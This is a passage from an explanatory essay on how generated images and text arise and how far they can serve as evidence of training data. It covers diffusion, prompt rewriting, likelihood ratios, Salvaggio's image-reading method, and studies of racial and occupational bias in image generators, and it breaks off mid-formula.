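# Reading AI-Generated Media as Evidence of How They Were Made

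## How a generated image or text comes about, and what makes it evidence

Generative AI models are programs that produce images, text, sound or video on request, after training on very large collections of things people have made. Since they reached a wide public in 2022, critics, journalists, lawyers and researchers have read their outputs as evidence of the pictures a company trained on, a policy it did not disclose, or the prejudices of a society. Art historians reason similarly when they use the pigments and saints in an altarpiece to infer which workshop painted it and which patron paid for it.

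Whether such an inference holds depends on how the output was produced. The conditions that shape it include the training data (the images, captions and texts the model learned from), the model itself, later rounds of training, the software a company puts around the model, the user's request, chance, and someone's decision to show this result rather than another. The inference is difficult mainly because quite different conditions can produce the same feature in a picture.

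The stages are easier to follow with an example. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf in its documentation for programmers.

### Data and captions

The history of that picture starts long before anyone types the request, when a developer gathers images and texts, mostly by running programs that copy them from web pages in bulk. The media theorist Somaini (2023), in *Algorithmic Images*, writes that a model can use an image only if it exists as a grid of pixels and comes with words, such as a label or a caption. Some of those words appeared beside the picture on its web page. Others come from people who tag photographs on social media, or from poorly paid workers on online labour platforms. Developers also have models write new, longer captions for old pictures, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3 in 2023.

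Captions matter because they determine what a word in a request can produce. If people often caption photographs of tabbies "cute", the model learns to associate the word with how tabbies look. Something that appears in many photographs but is never mentioned in their captions is hard to request by name.

Developers then remove duplicates, broken files, poor pictures and material they consider dangerous or illegal. Outsiders seldom learn the details. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model released in September, lists three kinds of source: public internet material, material obtained through partners, and material from users and from the company's own trainers and researchers. It also mentions filters against personal information and explicit content, but gives no proportions and names no collections. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the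 corresponding document for a Google model, the entry on training data refers readers to another model's document. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, observe that developers rarely disclose what their training data contains or why they chose it. That secrecy is a large part of why people try to work backwards from outputs.

### Noise and tokens

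Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and others that became famous in 2022, work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the caption and estimates the added noise. The program compares the estimate with the true noise and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this with an enormous number of pictures and at all noise levels, from light grain to complete static.

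Generation works in reverse, starting from pure static. The program has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. Early steps settle the broad layout, such as where the cat and the otter are, and later steps settle details such as fur and wool. The user's request takes the place of the caption. Many systems also strengthen the request's influence with a technique called guidance, in which the network makes one estimate with the request and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Strong guidance produces pictures that fit the request better and resemble one another more.

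Training leaves a set of parameters rather than a folder of pictures, although a model can sometimes reproduce particular training items almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Theorists of images often refer to the model's latent space. Somaini explains it as an abstract space of many dimensions in which each image or text has a position, given by a long list of numbers, that is nearer to some items and farther from others.

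A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow the beginning of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "the otter wore an orange", a model might give "scarf" a probability of 0.3 and "hat" a probability of 0.1 (invented figures), so different runs can end differently. A verbal habit in a language model is therefore a tendency to produce certain wording frequently, and a single sentence is poor evidence of one.

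A model can generate an image the same way, piece by piece. According to the *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, a third-party manual, OpenAI confirmed that the image generator built into GPT-4o worked like this. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1, the version it offered to developers, on October 23, 2026, so old claims about the system can no longer be tested on new outputs. OpenAI's safety documents for its 2026 image models don't describe how those models generate images.

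### Post-training

After this first training, a model imitates its data, good and bad. Developers then train it further to behave as they want, often using ratings from people who compare outputs, or automatic rewards. Klein and colleagues therefore describe a language model's text as a product of observed patterns and human preferences and feedback. A phrase or look that is common in the outputs may have been rare in the original data but popular with the raters.

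Post-training can also remove content from a model's output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test using prompts the company wrote to provoke forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, graders judged that 685 of 3,112 generated images (22.0%) broke the rules. In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons and can search the web before generating an image, the figure was 464 of 6,944 (6.7%). OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn such requests into harmless ones. A user who asks for something forbidden and receives something tame is seeing an effect of that post-training, and cannot conclude that the forbidden content was absent from the model's training data.

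### What a product does with a prompt in 2026

Hardly anyone now sends words straight to an image model. A product layer sits between the user and the model. It includes standing instructions, filters and prompt rewriting, which automatically alters requests.

In OpenAI's products, a language model checks the request against company policy and can refuse it. A second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and any uploaded pictures before they reach the image generator, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The chat model also revises the wording of the request. In the cat and otter example, the revised prompt published by OpenAI puts the scarf on the otter, which the original left slightly open, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly", in a "warm, heartwarming style". The user had asked for none of this. The added sentence is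 a direct and sufficient cause of the picture's sweetness, which a critic who saw only the picture might instead attribute to a training set full of greeting cards. The critic could still ask why the chat model tends to add such sentences. Programmers can read the revised prompt in the data returned with the image, but it isn't available to people who see the picture on social media.

The newest OpenAI models, released in November 2026, also plan before they render anything. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting that controls how much planning they do. Google's Nano Banana image models work similarly. Google's *Image generation with Gemini* describes a thinking process, on by default in one of them, that refines the composition first. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* lists Google Search among the tools of the current version, 2.1. Schmid's *Developer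 Guide* (2026) explains that the previous version could already fetch real pictures from the web and use them as visual context while generating. A detail in such an image may therefore come from a web page published the day the image was made, rather than from the training data.

How much the other conditions shape a picture depends on the prompt. One of the sample prompts in OpenAI's guide asks for a realistic outdoor crowd scene in Bethel, New York, on August 16, 1969, the place and time of the Woodstock festival, but doesn't name the festival. The user did not specify any hair, blankets or amplifiers that appear in the resulting picture. Short, open prompts therefore make better probes than long ones, because they specify less.

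### Chance and selection

A diffusion model starts from random static, and a language model draws each token at random, so the same request sent twice normally gives two different results. One output proves that a system can produce that kind of result, but learning how often it does so requires a sample of outputs made under the same known settings.

OpenAI illustrates its complexity setting with three pictures from one prompt, which asks for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship. At the low setting, the trophy has a crown on it. At medium, the cup has a laurel wreath, and at high, a large sign has moved from the foreground into the stands. These changes may not all come from the planning, because the company shows only one image for each setting. If a crown appeared on the trophy in three pictures out of ten whatever the setting (an invented figure), two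 pictures would differ on this point 42 times in 100 by chance.

Chance shapes each image, and then people and platforms select which ones are seen. A user makes a dozen pictures and posts one, a platform promotes some posts over others, and a critic picks the most striking for an essay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a feature for sharing the image that is "too good not to share", with the option to include the prompt. So the pictures in circulation are the ones that somebody found beautiful, funny or alarming. They come from a huge pool. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

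### Unwitting testimony

Historians have long practised this sort of inference. In *The Historian's Craft*, left unfinished at his death in 1944, the French medievalist Marc Bloch distinguished accounts written for readers, such as chronicles and memoirs, from remains that nobody meant as a record, such as the rubbish of a prehistoric village. He thought historians were right to put more and more trust in these "witnesses in spite of themselves". Deliberate accounts can also provide evidence their writers didn't intend to record. Medieval lives of the saints contain little reliable information about the saints, but a great deal about how people lived and thought in the biographer's own day. The British historian Arthur Marwick later called what a document's author set out to convey "witting testimony" and whatever else a historian can learn from it "unwitting testimony", which are now the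 usual English terms.

A stock photo agency's watermark in the corner of a generated picture seems to be a clear example of unwitting testimony, since nobody at the company that built the model wanted it there. The same picture may also carry witting testimony. OpenAI, for example, adds provenance data and an invisible watermark, SynthID, to its images so that others can tell where they came from. These marks identify the product that made the image but don't show what the model was trained on.

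The comparison with Bloch's villagers is imperfect for two reasons. First, a generated picture has no single author whose intentions could separate the deliberate parts from the accidental ones. Photographers, caption writers, raters, engineers and the user all wanted something, and a feature that one of them intended may be an accident from another's point of view. The user wanted the orange scarf, but nobody in particular wanted the heartwarming style, though it may be a distant result of somebody wanting fuller prompts. Second, the villagers had no idea that archaeologists would go through their rubbish, whereas developers know that outsiders study outputs, and they read the complaints and retrain. Bloch accepted that accidental sources could contain error or fraud, but thought that nobody had designed them to deceive posterity. With a commercial model in 2026 even that is uncertain, since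 people who expected someone to look for an embarrassing feature may have removed it.

### Evidence as a comparison

Bloch's distinction helps in finding promising features. It does not help much in deciding how far one of them supports a particular conclusion. For that there is a simple rule from probability theory: a feature supports a hypothesis about its cause only if the feature is more probable given that cause than given the rival causes. The measure is the likelihood ratio,

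likelihood ratio = P(feature, given cause A) ÷ P(feature, given cause B).

A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 favours neither, however striking the feature may seem. To reach a verdict, one multiplies the ratio by the odds one gave A against B before seeing the feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's watermark appears in 1 of every 1,000 outputs if the developer trained on the agency's pictures, and in 1 of every 10 million if it did not. The mark is then 10,000 times as likely if the developer used the pictures, so someone who had put the odds of such training at 1 to 100 should put them at 100 to 1 after seeing it. The mark is strong evidence even though it is rare in both cases, because its strength depends only on that ratio. A picture without the mark is almost no evidence either way, because 999 of every 1,000 outputs would lack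 it even if the developer had used the agency's pictures.

The ratio of 10,000 applies only if the alternative is that the model was never exposed to the agency's pictures in any form. Another possibility is that the product fetched a watermarked picture from the web while answering the request. If fetching would put the mark on 1 output in 2,000, the ratio between training and fetching is only 2. The strength of evidence depends on which explanations are being compared, and search tools have added one that did not exist for the generators of 2022.

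An image picked out because it has the agency's mark may be no evidence that the developer trained on the agency's pictures. Even if the developer had never used them, and the mark appeared in only 1 in 10 million images, 4 billion images a week would include about 400 with the mark. Someone is then practically certain to get one whether or not the pictures were in the training data, so the likelihood ratio for this fact is 1. A random sample of 10,000 outputs would still be evidence, because it should contain about ten marks if the pictures were in the training data and most likely none otherwise.

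A subject, such as a certain kind of political protest, may never appear in a model's images however often users request it. This could be because the model was trained on few such pictures or because the product filters them out. If either cause would make the subject disappear in 95 of 100 attempts (again an invented figure), the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the absence doesn't favor either explanation. Another feature would help if the two explanations predict it differently. For example, a lack of training data should lead to clumsy attempts at the subject, while a filter should lead to refusals.

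But a user may not be able to tell that a filter has acted. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the results varied greatly by subject. For sexual content, one of the two models produced an acceptable picture for 10.4% of the prompts, and the system blocked the result for 89.1%. For political content, the figures were 90.4% and 9.2%. A user can see a block, but when an acceptable picture appears in place of the requested one, it is much harder to tell whether the cause is a filter or a lack of training data. The two causes may both apply, because a developer who filters the training data deliberately leaves the model with fewer examples of a subject.

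### Cause, people and meaning

People who read outputs as evidence are often answering different questions without noticing. One question is what caused the output, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, would the cat and the otter still look so sweet without the added sentence? Someone with access to the system can find out by running it many times with the sentence and many times without it. An outsider can at least compare how likely the output would be in each case.

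An output can also be evidence about people, but this requires knowing both what caused the output and which people it reflects. A taste for heartwarming animals could belong to the people who posted photographs, those who wrote the captions, the raters, the employees who decided how the chat model should revise prompts, or the users whose favourites spread. These groups differ in country, age and pay, and none of them is society as a whole. Klein and colleagues distinguish culture as a group's way of life from culture as the works a group produces. They argue that training data come from people who belong to cultures, and that both the data and the model are themselves expressions of culture. If they are right, an output may show something about a body of works but very little about how the people who made those works live.

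Klein and colleagues write, "Models make words, but people make meaning". They appeal to Roland Barthes, the French critic who located a text's meaning in the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. On this view, a picture that nobody intended can still mean a good deal. One viewer may find the embrace of the cat and the otter tender, while another may see a predator holding its prey. Neither viewer needs the revised prompt to interpret the picture this way, and no experiment on the model would prove either of them wrong. But if the first viewer says the picture is tender because the internet is sentimental about animals, that is a claim about causes, and the sentence that the chat model added is evidence against it.

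## Faces and kissing couples: inferring what a training set contains

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so critics who want to know what a collection contains often have only a model's pictures to work from. In October 2022, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio proposed a way of reasoning from those pictures in *How to Read an AI Image*, an essay on his site, Cybernetic Forests. It opens with the claim that every AI-generated image is "an infographic about the dataset". A journal version with the same title (Salvaggio, 2023) tried the method on faces made by StyleGAN2 and kissing couples made by OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Anyone can download the photographs used to train the face model, but OpenAI has not released DALL·E 2's training data.

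### Images as infographics

In the Cybernetic Forests lecture *Critical TOPICS*, Salvaggio sets a generated kiss beside a map of a small area of London that marks cholera with black dots. He thinks a generated image, like an infographic, presents data in visual form. He doesn't consider it a photograph, since no camera recorded an event, or a collage of pieces cut from other pictures. Subjects that are common in the training pictures come out often and well, while rare ones come out seldom or badly. The August 2024 revision of Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image* compares this to the signal bars on a mobile phone, with a strong signal for something that appears 100,000 times in a million images and a weak one for something that appears 100 times.

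Salvaggio concedes that these infographics lack a key and labelled axes. This matters more than it may seem, because readers of the cholera map know the rule by which the mapmaker placed each dot, while someone looking at an awkward kiss has to guess what made it awkward. The cause could be the data, filters, words added to the prompt, or chance.

Roland Barthes explained how pictures carry social assumptions by distinguishing what an image literally shows, its denotation, from what it suggests to people who share a culture, its connotation. The best-known example in his *Mythologies* (1957) is a magazine cover that shows a young Black soldier in French uniform saluting, and connotes that France is a great empire whose subjects serve it loyally whatever their colour. Barthes called this kind of meaning myth. It is persuasive because the photograph seems only to record a fact, which makes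 a political arrangement look like the way things are. In the words that Cybernetic Forests quotes, myth turns "the social, the cultural, the ideological, and the historical into the natural".

A photographer can pass on a myth without meaning to. Salvaggio argues that an image model has no unconscious in which to hold such assumptions, but that the people who posted, captioned, collected and filtered its training pictures did hold them, and their choices left patterns in the data. If a model asked for "humans kissing" always returned a man and a woman, its pictures would present one kind of couple as what kissing looks like. That is an observation about what the pictures mean, but Salvaggio also makes a causal claim, that the pattern comes from the dataset.

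Salvaggio also borrows Barthes's remark that what is noted is by definition notable, and applies it to viewers, who should begin with whatever image catches their eye. Barthes was writing in 1966 about stories, in which even a useless detail means something because it belongs to a structure without noise. But a diffusion model starts from noise, and a detail that catches the eye may be an accident of one run.

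The procedure in Cybernetic Forests begins with one such image and a plain description of it. The critic then generates more images from the same prompt. Nine are enough to start, because they fit in a grid, but Salvaggio recommends 18 or 27 and has sometimes made 90 to 120. The critic lists the images' consistent strengths and weaknesses, then asks what data would have to be present to explain the strengths and what would have to be absent to explain the weaknesses. The critic looks for answers in the training data, or in a similar collection if the data are closed. Next, the critic considers the model's technical limits and what Salvaggio calls interventions, such as content filters, and only then interprets the pattern and asks what assumptions would produce it. Finally, the critic starts over with randomly chosen outputs and checks how many of them fit the theory.

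### Distorted faces and an open dataset

StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2, both from the chip company NVIDIA, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design than the diffusion models described above. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores how real a picture seems. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real photographs from generated pictures, and the generator to raise its pictures' scores. These face generators use no captions or prompts. NVIDIA trained them on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

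Cybernetic Forests' *This Black Woman Does Not Exist* recounts how Salvaggio came to the subject by accident, when he wanted to add a varied group of generated faces to Wikimedia Commons, the image library that supplies Wikipedia. The generator easily produced convincing images of white women, but he had to generate hundreds of images of women to get one passable image of a Black woman, because the faces that looked Black to him often lacked detail or were badly distorted. He guessed that the training set contained too few Black women for the model to learn enough about their faces.

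He then went through four folders holding about 4,000 FFHQ portraits and found 102 with Black women, or 2.55%. Four other folders of the same size contained 1,152 with white women, or 28.8%. If the folders are effectively a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the smaller figure is about half a percentage point. Salvaggio points out that he is one white man judging strangers' race and gender from photographs, a weakness the margin of error doesn't cover.

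A later count agrees with Salvaggio's and confirms his prediction about the dataset. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers label 1,000 randomly chosen FFHQ portraits, with three workers answering each question. The workers labelled 69% of the faces white, 4% Black and 27% neither.

The prediction was also fairly safe, because NVIDIA warned when it released the photographs that they inherited all of Flickr's biases. Someone who had read the warning might have predicted the shortage without looking at any generated faces. A correct prediction doesn't show that the shortage caused the distortion. Testing that requires changing the mix of faces and retraining the model.

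Maluleke and colleagues did this with a relative of StyleGAN2. They took photographs from FairFace, a dataset with race labels, and built three training sets of 12,000 faces: 80% Black and 20% white, 50% of each, and 20% Black and 80% white. They trained a generator on each set and had workers label the generated faces. The racial proportions matched those in the training set to within sampling error in all three cases, and also for a generator trained on FFHQ. This is good support for part of the infographic claim. With a bare generator and a large sample, the share of outputs with a feature can be a fair estimate of its share in the training data.

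But Salvaggio had reasoned mainly from the quality of the faces, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Maluleke and colleagues showed workers pairs of generated faces and asked which was more likely to be fake. Among the 25 Black faces judged most realistic, 57% came from the generator trained mostly on Black faces, after correcting for how many each generator had made. Among the top 500, the three generators were almost level, at 35%, 33% and 32%. In a simpler test, workers judged single images real or fake, and their answers showed no clear relationship with the training mix. The workers were also not neutral, since they preferred the white face to the Black one 55.2% of the time when comparing real photographs.

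A setting called truncation could also have affected what Salvaggio saw. It moves the generator's inputs towards their average, which makes the faces cleaner but more alike, and public demonstrations often use it. With a generator trained on FFHQ, Maluleke and colleagues found that strong truncation cut the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%. If a generator keeps the dataset's proportions, about one image in 39 should show a Black woman, and the share among images of women should be higher. Salvaggio needed hundreds of attempts to get a good image of a Black woman. Poor rendering could explain this, but so could truncation, and his account doesn't give the setting.

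The discriminator may also have contributed. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the discriminator of a later model, StyleGAN3, to score the FFHQ portraits it had learned from. They had people label a sample from the 100 highest-scoring and the 100 lowest-scoring portraits. Black faces were the largest group in the low-scoring sample, and the high-scoring sample had none. Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain this, because some rare features scored very well. Pink hair, which is uncommon in FFHQ, appeared in many of the top images, and scores rose with brightness although very bright pictures are unusual in the set. Grissom and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data can't fully account for the scores. They expect a biased discriminator to produce a biased generator, which is plausible because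 the two train together, but they measured only the discriminator's scores, not generated faces.

So FFHQ does contain few Black women, which probably explains why they were rare among the outputs. It is less certain how much of the distortion their scarcity explains.

### Awkward kisses and a closed dataset

For the other case, Cybernetic Forests starts from a DALL·E 2 picture of a white couple in which a woman kisses a man who seems reluctant. His lips protrude, and his eyes and ears are misshapen. Salvaggio set nine more images beside it, made with the prompt "studio photography of humans kissing" and some additional wording. All were close-ups with convincing skin and professional lighting. Every couple was a man and a woman, and only one was multiracial. The lips were never quite right, and the partners hesitated as if an invisible barrier separated them. Salvaggio writes that it was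 as if the machine had never studied photographs of people kissing.

He thought this might be because OpenAI's collection contained no images of kissing, or none of people of the same sex kissing. Since he couldn't inspect the collection, he searched LAION, an open dataset of web images and captions that other developers used to train Stable Diffusion. A search for "photograph of humans kissing" brought up stock photographs of actors posing as couples. A search for "kissing" alone brought up almost only women, mostly kissing each other. Salvaggio attributes this to the amount of pornography on the web.

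If DALL·E 2 had learned from similar data, its images should have included plenty of women kissing women, so Salvaggio looked for something that had removed them. OpenAI had documented that it filtered sexual images out of the training data, found in an audit that its first filter had reduced the number of generated images of women in general, and adjusted the filter. When Salvaggio asked for two men kissing, DALL·E 2 produced an image, but it flagged his request for two women kissing as explicit. He didn't try variations, for fear that OpenAI would ban him. He concluded that a filter had most likely removed kissing women from the training data along with pornography, leaving a model that showed kissing as something men and women do together.

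The refusal shows that in 2022 OpenAI's system blocked at least one request for two women kissing, while it accepted a similar request for two men. This may not reflect anyone's considered view of lesbians. If pictures of women kissing on the web are often pornographic, an automatic filter trained on them could have learned the association without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. Either way, as with other forbidden subjects, a blocked request reveals little about what the training set contains.

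That block could not have affected the nine images either, because their prompt said "humans". A filter on the training data could explain why no same-sex couple appeared, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI's collection may have differed from LAION before any filtering. The wording of captions may matter too. The LAION search closest to Salvaggio's prompt returned posed stock photographs, and if most of those showed a man with a woman, even a model trained on unfiltered data would tend to produce such couples for that prompt. With only nine images, the absence could also be due to chance. Hidden edits to the prompt are also possible, since Offert and Phan (2024) describe how OpenAI added words to some DALL·E 2 prompts without telling users.

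Salvaggio himself suggests some alternative explanations for the stiffness of the kisses. The model may have learned from stock photographs of actors kissing stiffly and imitated them well. Image models of the time were also bad at drawing places where bodies touch or fold, as hands with too many fingers showed, and may have had the same trouble with lips pressed together. Or a filter may have removed passionate kisses. The revised Cybernetic Forests essay adds that the images in the online edition, unlike those in the journal, were "deliberately exaggerated for illustration purposes", so the online grid doesn't show how stiff DALL·E 2's kisses usually were.

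The inference about faces is stronger mainly because it could be tested. Salvaggio predicted that the model's training set contained few Black women, and a high count would have refuted him. Searching LAION could not refute his inference about the kisses in the same way. If the search had returned mostly men kissing women, he could have said that the pictures reflected the data. It returned women, and he inferred that OpenAI had intervened. The claim that an image reflects "the dataset and the human decisions behind it" fits both results, so neither supports it over rival claims.

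The narrower claim about a filter is testable in principle. OpenAI could count the kisses in its data before and after filtering, or a researcher could train the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of an open dataset and compare the couples each one generates. Without such a test, outputs can mislead. Cybernetic Forests reports that DALL·E 2 later began to return same-sex and multiracial couples for the same kind of prompt because OpenAI had started adding words such as "gay" and "Asian" to prompts. A critic who saw only the later images and used the same method might have inferred that the training set was diverse.

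### How many images are enough

Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, object to a habit they find throughout humanities writing on AI, in which a critic types a prompt, gets a wrong or offensive answer, and judges the whole system by it. They call these "n=1" experiments, with n meaning sample size. The same prompt may give a different answer a minute later, and the product itself may have changed by then. Their example is the prompt "A photograph of a perfect human hand with five fingers", which used to produce hands with extra fingers. The arguments critics had built on this error lost most of their force once developers fixed it.

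Offert and Dhaliwal argue that probabilistic systems "necessarily require a probabilistic form of critique". They point out that Alan Turing's 1950 test already took this form. Turing predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person, which is a claim about a rate over many conversations. Offert and Dhaliwal think close interpretation still has a place, and they don't want scholars simply to copy engineers' benchmarks. But they warn that people who study only inputs and outputs tend to develop "folk theories", which seem to work but no longer reflect how the system operates.

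Salvaggio's method partly meets this objection, since it tells critics to generate a series and not to rely on one image. His refused prompt doesn't meet it. Whether nine images are enough depends on the claim, and the calculation is short. Suppose a feature appears in a proportion p of all the images that a system makes from one prompt, and that the images are independent of one another. The probability that none of n images shows it is

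P(none in n images) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that such a result leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of nine images has the feature, the 95% upper bound on its rate, p, is about 28%. At that rate, nine images would all lack the feature 5 times in 100, and at higher rates less often.

| Independent images, none with the feature | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
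|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Salvaggio's own sample sizes range from 9 to 120. The last row corresponds to a 2023 investigation of stereotypes by the news site Rest of World, which, according to Cybernetic Forests, applied his method with 3,000 images per prompt.

Nine images of kissing couples, all of a man and a woman, are therefore compatible with a system that produces same-sex couples a quarter of the time. If the true rate were one in ten (an invented number), nine images would include no same-sex couple 39% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if a filter had removed such couples entirely. The likelihood ratio in favour of the filter is 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, which is weak evidence. We can infer even less from the single multiracial couple, because one in nine is compatible with any true rate from about 0.3% to 48%. Finding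 no same-sex couple in 90 images would almost rule out a rate of one in ten.

These figures apply only if the critic keeps every image or chooses among them at random. Salvaggio writes that downloading images at random is "a mistake" early on, and that the critic should instead collect other images that stand out, to work out why the original did. That is a sensible way to find an idea, but it makes the calculation invalid, because the formula assumes that an image's chance of entering the sample doesn't depend on whether it has the feature.

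Suppose 30% of the couples a system generates are same-sex, and a critic is collecting pictures that resemble a striking one of a man and a woman. Suppose also that the critic is therefore only a tenth as likely to choose a picture of a same-sex couple as one of a man and a woman (both numbers are invented). Same-sex couples would then make up about 4% of the chosen pictures. Nine random pictures would include no same-sex couples only 4% of the time, but nine chosen ones would include none 69% of the time. The critic would probably end up with a grid of men kissing women and wrongly infer from the formula that same-sex couples were rare. A larger collection chosen the same way wouldn't help.

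Salvaggio's last step is the right remedy, provided the critic decides what to count before looking and uses new images, not the ones that suggested the idea. His 2022 account of the kisses reports the result only loosely: some pictures showed believable emotion, and few or none showed lips that met properly. He says the method yields "insights, not real statistical claims", though anyone who wants numbers can add them. His position is reasonable for questions about meaning, but saying that a dataset contains few examples of something is a claim about quantity, even without a figure.

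Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, accepts the objection to "n=1" but still sees reason to look at samples. He compares judging a system by one output to judging whether a die is fair from a single throw. Besides large-scale measurement, he suggests reading many outputs, under many conditions, until one acquires a "probabilistic intuition" for what the system tends to do. Surfers similarly learn to anticipate a swell without solving the equations physicists use to describe waves. Bajohr thinks people need both kinds of knowledge, and that neither replaces the other. He adds that a critic has to read a series of outputs to describe a style, because style is only visible across a series.

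The comparison holds well for predicting outputs. Someone who has looked at several hundred DALL·E 2 couples can guess what the next four will look like and check the guess within a minute, much as a surfer soon finds out whether he has judged a wave correctly. This practice could also help a critic notice features worth counting, such as the odd gap between the partners' faces. Bajohr says that such intuition can only sketch tendencies and likelihoods, and doesn't claim that it reveals how a system works inside.

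Guesses about training data seldom get that kind of correction. A critic may look at a thousand images of kisses, become increasingly certain that a filter is responsible, and never learn whether this is true. Critics could develop a feel for datasets by practising on models whose data are open, writing down a guess about the collection before counting what is in it, as Salvaggio did with FFHQ. But the skill might not carry over to a commercial product that adds filters and rewrites prompts.

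## Portraits of occupations: whether outputs mirror the data or society

The face generators that Maluleke and colleagues trained kept the racial proportions of their training photographs, but they took no prompts. A system that draws "an engineer" has to connect a word with a kind of person. If it mostly draws men, that could be because most engineers are men, because photographs captioned "engineer" show a smaller share of women than the profession has, or because the system exaggerates the imbalance in its data. Since 2022, researchers have tried to separate these explanations with audits, requesting many portraits of people in named occupations and counting who appears.

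### The first audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They compared the faces with self-reported demographic figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their program classed 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women. They called this stereotype amplification because the pictures exaggerated existing differences among workers.

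In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied images of 146 professions from three systems that were prominent then but have since been superseded: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. To avoid assigning a gender to anyone in the pictures, they generated 2,040 reference portraits from 68 prompts that named various combinations of gender and ethnicity, and used a program to sort the portraits into 24 clusters by visual resemblance. They then matched each portrait of a worker to a cluster and counted how many fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms in the reference prompts.

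| Professions, grouped by women's share of US workers | Women among workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

All three systems drew more women for professions that employ more women, but DALL·E 2's pictures tilted towards men in general. It drew far too few women even for the fifth of professions with the highest share of women, where a system that amplified stereotypes would have drawn too many. Luccioni and colleagues warn that they couldn't tell what text the model received, since OpenAI was by then adding words to some prompts.

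A recent audit, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), found a similar tilt. When the prompt gave just an occupation's name, Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Women are 47.1% of employed people in the United States. If their share of these 67 occupations were close to that average, a system that matched the workforce would have drawn about 30 women. Most of the 11 were jobs that women dominate, such as nurse and dental hygienist.

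### Outputs, training images and workers

These audits compare outputs with the workforce, but readers often take the results as findings about training data. Suppose women are 40% of beekeepers, 25% of the people in training images captioned "beekeeper", and 10% of the beekeepers a model draws.

The drop from 40% to 25% happens before any model exists. It reflects which beekeepers people photograph, publish and caption, and which of those pictures the developer collected and kept. The drop from 25% to 10% happens later, and could come from training, the settings used for generation, the product layer, or a mismatch between the prompt and the captions. An auditor who knows only the 40% and the 10% can't tell how much of the 30-point gap comes from each cause. Even if the model drew 40% women, that wouldn't prove it mirrors society, because something, perhaps a deliberate adjustment by the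 developer, would have raised the share from the 25% in the training images.

The workforce figure can also be a poor benchmark, because one occupation label can cover jobs with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion and found that women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists. They compared this with a workforce figure of 48%, which combines physicists, about 20% of whom are women, with psychologists, about 75% of whom are. If the pictures show people who look like physicists, the best model's gap almost disappears. "Cleaner" has the same problem, since women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers.

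### Captions that mention gender

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the gap between training images and outputs. They could do this because Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on LAION, the open collection that Salvaggio searched for kisses. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 images from each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. They compared these with 500 training images per occupation, drawn at random from those whose captions named it. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to label the people in both sets as women or men, and kept only pictures with a single face and a label to which CLIP assigned a probability of at least 90%.

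They defined amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

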